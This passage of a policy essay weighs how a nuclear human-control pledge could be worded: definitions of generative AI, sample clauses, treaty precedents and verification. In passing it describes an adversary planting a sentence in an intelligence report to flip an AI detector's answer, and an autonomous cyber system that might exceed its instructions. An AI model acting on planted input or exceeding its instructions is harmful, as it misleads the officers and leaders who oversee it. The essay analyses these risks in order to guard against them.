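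A definition based on the training objective would cover models trained by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of their own data, such as the next word or a hidden patch of an image. Both the American and the European definitions of large models mention this method. But a definition based on it would wrongly include the TerraMind flood mapper and an image-recognition system, described in the European Commission's guidelines, that learns by predicting missing pixels. It would not cover the small classifier trained on a language model's scores, because that classifier was trained to imitate the scores. The word "generative" is a further complication, because statisticians have long used it for any model of how the input data arise. In that sense, the naive Bayes spam filters of the 1990s were generative, although they only labeled emails.

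Defining generative AI by its output is closer to what most people mean by the term. Under this definition, a system is generative if it produces text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. This excludes the yes/no detector, and also the planning pipeline if only its final output counts. But it wrongly includes an old program that inserts a time and place into a prepared sentence, and software that sharpens a blurred satellite picture.

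It is also unclear how many possible outputs a system needs before it stops being a classifier. An alert form with ten fields and 20 permitted entries in each allows about 10 trillion different reports (20¹⁰). Engineers would have approved each entry in advance, but nobody could review every combination. A misleading combination of correct-looking entries could alarm a duty officer.

A test of generality, like the one the EU uses to define general-purpose AI, would miss a model trained only to write warning reports, although such a model could report a missile that does not exist. The Commission regards speech transcription models as too narrow to qualify, yet in 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the transcripts they obtained from OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. An intelligence agency that used a similar model on intercepted calls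 could pass invented words to its analysts. A test of generality alone would also wrongly cover a broad image model that people use only to assign labels.

Thresholds make a test of generality easier to apply but more arbitrary. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore crosses the EU's threshold of 10²³ operations when its training text grows from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. An officer reading the model's reports would probably not notice that its legal category had changed.

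The remaining option is to measure what a system does. Testers could give it the same input 1,000 times and call it generative if the answers varied. This would measure a real hazard without requiring access to the model's weights. But Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showed in September 2025 that the result may depend little on the model. With deliberate randomness switched off, a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to one request in 1,000 attempts, because differences in how the server grouped requests caused small numerical differences. After the engineers changed the code that does the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

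A test that defines generative AI by whether its answers vary for the same input would exclude a generative model modified to answer consistently, even though that model could still invent a fact and would repeat it every time. The test would also wrongly include a conventional simulation that uses random numbers to estimate where debris will fall. Repeatability is a sensible requirement for software that advises leaders, but it does not distinguish generative AI from other software.

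Combining the tests helps only up to a point. Requiring a system to meet two of them, as the Commission's rule on compute and output does, wrongly includes fewer systems but misses more. Requiring only one of the two has the opposite effect.

### Judging the finished system

Defenders of the distinction can accept all of this about models and still argue that the distinction holds for deployed systems. An officer can see whether the screen shows one of two labels or a paragraph of prose, and an engineer can check whether the software between the model and the screen lets through anything other than those labels. On this view, the yes/no detector is a classifier, and it becomes generative AI when the centre lets it produce prose. EU law already has some of the necessary concepts, because the European Commission's text of Article 3 defines models separately from systems and ties a system's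 "intended purpose" to its specific context and conditions of use.

A system's possible outputs are a better guide than its training to whether it needs extra safeguards, because most of the hazards peculiar to generative AI come from open-ended output. A system that can show an officer only "launch" or "no launch" cannot produce a false citation or a persuasive case for a strike.

But the screen may not show everything the system generates. Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. If the detector does this, its one-word answer may depend on a detail it made up in that reasoning. The planning pipeline has the same problem because the risky text passes between the language model and the solver, where no officer sees it. Engineers would have to look for open-ended output at every connection inside the system. Software can record reasoning and code, but an intermediate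 radar picture like TerraMind's is harder to find because it may exist only as numbers inside the model.

Limiting the output also doesn't prevent someone from manipulating the input. Suppose the centre gives the detector an intelligence report along with each infrared frame. An adversary who planted a sentence in that report might change a "no" to a "yes", and the officer would see an ordinary label. The system would still have this weakness of language models, even though its output looked like a classifier's.

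A deployed system can also change quickly. During an alarm, officers may reasonably want to know why the detector output "yes", and a technician could remove the two-word restriction so that the model could generate an explanation. That would take minutes and leave the weights unchanged. An assessment from the previous month would then be out of date, so somebody would have to repeat it after every software change, including those made under pressure.

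Whether a system produces open-ended output is visible mainly to its owner. Inspectors with security clearances could examine a warning centre on behalf of Congress, so a domestic law could use the distinction. A foreign government has no such access and could not tell whether a rival's model was returning labels or writing assessments. A promise about generative AI would give it little reassurance on that point.

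A human-control pledge should not be limited to generative AI, even if inspectors could identify it perfectly. A detector that could launch missiles by itself would need only two outputs, fire and wait, so it would count as an ordinary classifier and fall outside the pledge.

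## What wording would cover new kinds of AI without forbidding useful automation?

A pledge can cover new kinds of AI and still allow useful automation by stating which acts people must perform before a nuclear launch and leaving the choice of software open. This wording forbids automatic launch triggers of any design but allows radar software. It is weaker on AI advice, because a leader could perform every required act while relying entirely on a language model's account of the crisis. A separate annex with stricter rules for AI that advises on nuclear use would address most of that problem.

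### Three clauses and six machines

The three clauses below are illustrations, not proposals from any government. The generative clause names one kind of AI and the jobs it may not do:

> "We will not use generative AI to summarise intelligence for a decision on nuclear use, to recommend such use, or to send or carry out an order for it."

The all-AI clause starts from a general ban and lists exceptions:

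> "We will not use AI to inform, make or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons, except to detect and track missiles, to maintain equipment and to keep communications working. AI includes software that follows rules written by people."

The human-act clause names no technology:

> "We will not launch a nuclear weapon unless an authorized person has decided on that launch, a second person has checked that the outgoing order matches the decision, and a crew has verified the order and released the weapon by its own acts. If the launch responds to a warning of attack, a person must first have judged the warning to be real. Switching on a system in advance does not count as any of these acts."

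Applied to the six test systems, they give these results:

| System | Generative clause | All-AI clause | Human-act clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trigger | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| B: warning software | Allowed, no human check | Allowed, no human check | Allowed if a person judges the warning |
| C: classifier | Allowed, no human check | Allowed, no human check | Allowed if a person judges the warning |
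| D: summariser | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, no check on the summary |
| E: adviser | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, no check on the advice |
| F: sending agent | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed if a person checks the outgoing order |

The generative clause does not cover the trigger, and neither would any other pledge limited to generative AI. It is also too strict about the systems it does cover. It would forbid a summary even if an analyst had compared it line by line with the original reports, and it would forbid an agent that found a working link through a damaged network even if staff read the message before it left.

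The all-AI clause covers the trigger only because it counts rule-based software as AI, so it also covers the computers that aim land-based missiles, which none of the exceptions mentions. Drafters could add an exception for those computers, and more as they found other machines they had overlooked. A useful future tool, such as a better detector of forged launch orders, would be illegal until every party agreed to exempt it.

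The clause's exceptions are also easy to stretch. The owner of the sending agent would say that the agent "keeps communications working". In the Soviet arrangement where the warning signal also unlocked the launch codes, the exception for detecting missiles would arguably cover software that did both. But the clause needs that exception because early-warning systems are already partly automated, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data.

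The human-act clause needs no exception for radar because it does not restrict any machine that people use to reach a decision. It roughly matches what having a human "in the loop" has meant in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* quotes a description in which people checked and analysed the information from the command system, dealt with technical problems and made the launch decisions.

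The clause does not address the influence of the summariser and the adviser. The officer who judges a warning might have only the adviser's assessment to rely on, and the officer's decision would still count as a human judgement under the clause.

It might also forbid some existing arrangements that are not obviously dangerous. Russian silo missiles can reportedly respond to a signal from command rockets without any action by their own crews. Russia would have to change that, or negotiators would have to count the people who launch the command rockets as the crew. In Britain, each prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who opened one could make the decision as a person with authority, but a second person would have no outgoing order to check, so the clause would need a sentence for that case.

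### How older treaties dealt with new technology

Arms control negotiators have faced this drafting problem before, with poisons, missile defences and cruise missiles.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the successful one. Its drafters knew that chemists would keep inventing poisons, so they defined chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list. The definition covers any toxic chemical or ingredient for one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty also has lists, called schedules, but they only determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may look into.

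In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Novichoks were not yet on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. The treaty's members added them the following year. Chlorine is still not on any schedule, and a waterworks can use it freely, but the Syrian air force broke the treaty when its helicopters dropped cylinders of it on towns.

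A human-control pledge could copy this structure, with a general rule that doesn't go out of date and a list used only to identify systems that need extra scrutiny. If the list fell behind the technology, some systems would get too little scrutiny, but the outdated list wouldn't permit anything the rule forbids.

The convention also shows how an exception can lead to disputes, because it permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception covered such drugs, and it was 2021 before the members voted that it did not cover their use as aerosols. An exception for "early warning" would risk the same kind of dispute.

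The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 went wrong in a more instructive way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles. They defined these defences by function, then described them as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a supplement, Agreed Statement D, they agreed to discuss specific limits on defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, if these appeared.

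For 13 years, American governments took the treaty to forbid developing or testing any space-based defence, whatever its technology. The Reagan administration wanted to test lasers and other new devices in space, and in October 1985 it announced that the ban on development and testing applied only to the technologies of 1972, and that Statement D restricted only the deployment of newer ones. Its lawyers argued that the negotiators would otherwise not have needed a separate statement about new technology. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected this reading, as did Senator Sam Nunn, who reviewed the negotiating and ratification records. In practice, the administration kept its tests within the older interpretation, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

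The special provision for future technology gave lawyers a reason to argue that the main text covered only older technology. A pledge that banned "automated systems" and promised in a separate paragraph to discuss "future forms of AI" would give them the same argument. Drafters should make the general rule complete on its own and state explicitly that any annex adds to it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the opposite problem, because its definition covered a machine its negotiators hadn't considered. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up through aerodynamic lift over most of its flight. When the United States later flew armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper, Russia argued that they met this definition.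 Russia had a case under the literal wording, since the drones had wings, weapons, enough range and no pilot. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return and land.

The two governments never settled the question, although the treaty had set up a commission for such disputes. The treaty ended in 2019 over a different dispute, about a Russian cruise missile that the United States said was illegal. But whenever the missile came up, Russia could accuse the United States in return over the drones.

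The word "launch" creates a similar problem in the human-act clause. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. A crew could release such a weapon during a crisis, and its software could decide days later whether to attack. The clause would allow this because the crew would have "launched" the weapon in the ordinary sense. To prevent that, the clause would have to require the human acts before the weapon is committed to a target.

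### A general rule with an annex for AI advice

The layered version keeps the human-act clause as its core, with one more sentence for weapons like Poseidon: "If a weapon can wait after leaving its launcher, people must perform these acts before it is committed to a target." It then adds an annex, again only as an illustration:

> "If AI recommends or ranks options that include nuclear use, a trained person must compare its advice with the original readings and reports before the advice reaches a leader, and must be able to hold it back. We will not use such advice when there is no time for this check. This annex adds to the main rule and does not narrow it."

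The core forbids the trigger. It allows the warning software and the classifier to keep running under an officer's judgement, and it allows the sending agent if somebody reads the outgoing order. The annex covers the adviser, which staff could use in peacetime or in a slow crisis after a person had checked its work. In a missile attack that left the president less than ten minutes to decide, the staff would probably have to do without it.

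This draft still doesn't cover the summariser, because it recommends nothing, and that looks like a mistake. A summary that omits the fact that radar detected nothing can influence a leader as strongly as a recommendation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a related point in September. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the gravest risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and ends up "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. The annex could address this concern by also covering AI that "writes an account of a crisis for those who decide". The drawback is that a person would have to check more documents, and some would reach leaders later.

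Putting "AI" in an annex also limits the harm from a bad definition. If a government insists that its advisory software is a conventional planning program and not AI, it escapes the annex, but a person must still judge the warning, decide on the launch and check the order. Under the generative clause, the government could use the same argument to escape every obligation. None of the five tests for separating generative AI from other software is reliable enough to determine whether a government has any obligations.

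The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* considers "human control" insufficient when leaders depend on assessments written by AI. The annex also makes the phrase more specific by requiring access to the original evidence and enough time to read it. It does not set a minimum time, and governments would probably not accept one.

An objection from the other side is that the annex would keep a useful tool from leaders when they most need it. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that nuclear strategy is about anticipating an adversary's response, and that if AI models predict this better than people do, "it's irresponsible not to use them." Heritage wants such a model to be a single input, with humans choosing the action and the targets. The annex permits that whenever there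 is time for a check, so the two conflict only in the shortest crises. Even then, the argument assumes that the model predicts better than an experienced officer, and there are no cases to show whether it does, because two nuclear powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes.

### What experts proposed in 2026

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai give recommendations from an American and a Chinese perspective. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

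Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems, according to the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

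These proposals show a gap in all the clauses above. Even the layered version would not cover an AI agent that broke into a rival's warning network, because the agent would not launch a weapon. Yet the rival might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. A separate sentence could require that any cyberattack on another state's nuclear command system be ordered by a person. It would be better not to limit that sentence to AI, since a self-spreading program with fixed rules could do the same damage.

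Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls for "firebreaks" in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). These automated safeguards would block any step towards nuclear use unless a human had approved it. He would also keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a war.

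A pledge against every automated system would forbid firebreaks, which are automated but are among the better safety devices available. Another advantage of physical disconnection is that it keeps working if someone changes the software. But requiring it would have ruled out the Soviet lock that opened on a warning signal, even though that lock was also a useful safeguard. On targeting, Kimball is stricter than the annex, which would let planners consult an AI model in peacetime as long as a person checked its advice.

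Perry World House, which launched a project on these questions in November, focuses more on what governments would accept. It thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than either traditional arms control or other AI agreements, because concern about AI has already produced some cooperation. It also plays down the worry that any text will soon be obsolete. It argues that the pace that matters is how fast militaries can absorb AI, which is slow enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years.

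That seems right for launch equipment, which governments replace over decades, but it is less reassuring for the intelligence staffs around that equipment, who can adopt a new commercial model in weeks. Shanahan worries about the systems these staffs use. This difference in speed is another reason to keep the core fixed and let governments revise the annex more often.

### What another country could check

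Satellite photos can show missile silos but not what software a command post runs. Even if inspectors were allowed inside, a technician could install a different program after they left. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* predicts that low trust and the difficulty of verification will delay any shared American and Chinese view on autonomy in nuclear command.

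Official positions are currently unclear, so outsiders mostly have to guess where states apply human control. SIPRI (2026) used technical, media and industry reports to identify where China, India and the United States may be applying it.

Publishing doctrine would be the easiest improvement. A government could name the post that assesses a warning, the official who decides, and the people who check and release an order. Rivals could compare this account with what they observed in exercises or learned from spies. The government would be embarrassed if its account were exposed as false, but doctrine alone could not rule out a secret trigger.

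Fail-safe reviews go deeper by periodically and independently examining whether nuclear and related systems are safe from accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that take account of AI, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. A government has its own reason to do this honestly, because it doesn't want an accidental launch either. Other countries would learn much less, perhaps only that the review took place and what an unclassified summary contained.

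In the Arms Control Association's September article, Kimball also asks for independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their AI tools. He has suggested a standing group of government experts to receive such reports. States are very unlikely to give foreign auditors access to their nuclear command systems, so the auditors would probably have to be independent of the military but not of the state.

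Notifications work well when the other side can observe the event being announced. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to announce test launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and each can check the other's announcements with its own satellites. An update to a warning model involves no such visible event. The European Leadership Network more sensibly suggests revisiting how countries notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems, or systems with both nuclear and conventional roles. It also wants governments to test their hotlines regularly and create new ones, including for incidents involving AI.

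Jiang proposed a dedicated US–China military hotline for such incidents, so that either government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental or still under investigation. But calls might go unanswered. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who noted that Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Regular tests would not prevent this delay, but they would at least show whether the line was staffed.

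Without a shared glossary, the two sides might not recognise a breach, though a glossary cannot verify compliance. The teams from Brookings and Tsinghua found early on that they lacked common definitions (Brookings, 2025). In August 2024 they published parallel glossaries of AI terms, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, which show each side what the other means but do not commit either to a common meaning. Jiang's request two years later for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" suggests that the hardest term still has no agreed definition. A technology-neutral pledge would need definitions of "decision", "warning" and "release" more urgently than a definition of "AI".

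The technology a pledge covers affects how much evidence of compliance a government can show. To prove that it keeps a ban on generative AI, a government would have to open its software to people it does not trust. Compliance with a ban on all AI with exceptions would be even harder to prove, because the government would have to account for every program and explain which exception applies. Under the human-act clause, the government can show people at work without revealing any code. It can describe their posts and training, and invite observers to an exercise in which officers question a false warning and refuse to pass it on.

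Compliance is easiest to show when the pledge covers the widest range of technology, provided that it specifies what humans must do. Showing compliance gives evidence that the people are there, but it cannot prove that no hidden channel bypasses them. Narrower wording has one advantage. Perry World House observes that the standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme. The annex could use such a standard for models that advise on nuclear use.

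### Would exact wording cost the agreement?

China accepted the short Lima sentence but not the longer texts from Seoul and the UN. A sceptic could conclude that vagueness made the agreement possible, and that a clause listing four human acts would attract only countries that already do what it requires. States also prefer to avoid committing themselves while a technology is new, as Perry World House acknowledges.

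This argument has some merit, but a sentence can be easy to sign because it requires the signatories to give up nothing. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the subject of the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". Jiang makes the more practical objection that two countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The ABM Treaty shows how such a dispute can arise, since its loose wording about new technology caused no trouble until one party wanted to build some and the parties disagreed over the existing text.

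In comments to the UN, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law, according to the Arms Control Association. Yet its own report to the 2026 NPT conference promises that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role", which is no clearer. Russia may simply prefer its own vague wording. But if its objection is sincere, a list of acts should suit it better than another phrase like "meaningful human control".

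The phrase "any system" is broad but leaves little room for dispute, unlike "critical" and "meaningful." A pledge can therefore omit any mention of a particular technology, as the Lima sentence did, and still state exactly what people must do.

Leaders could repeat the short sentence and let officials work out which acts it covers. In May, the American think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that Trump and Xi move their discussions of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Chinese scholars have suggested similarly modest steps. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the existing consensus to other nuclear powers, while a colleague considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrower work, including a dialogue on terminology.

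If some countries still refuse anything longer than the Lima sentence, the others can keep it as the common text and publish their own lists of human acts as national doctrine, which they can do without anyone else's consent.
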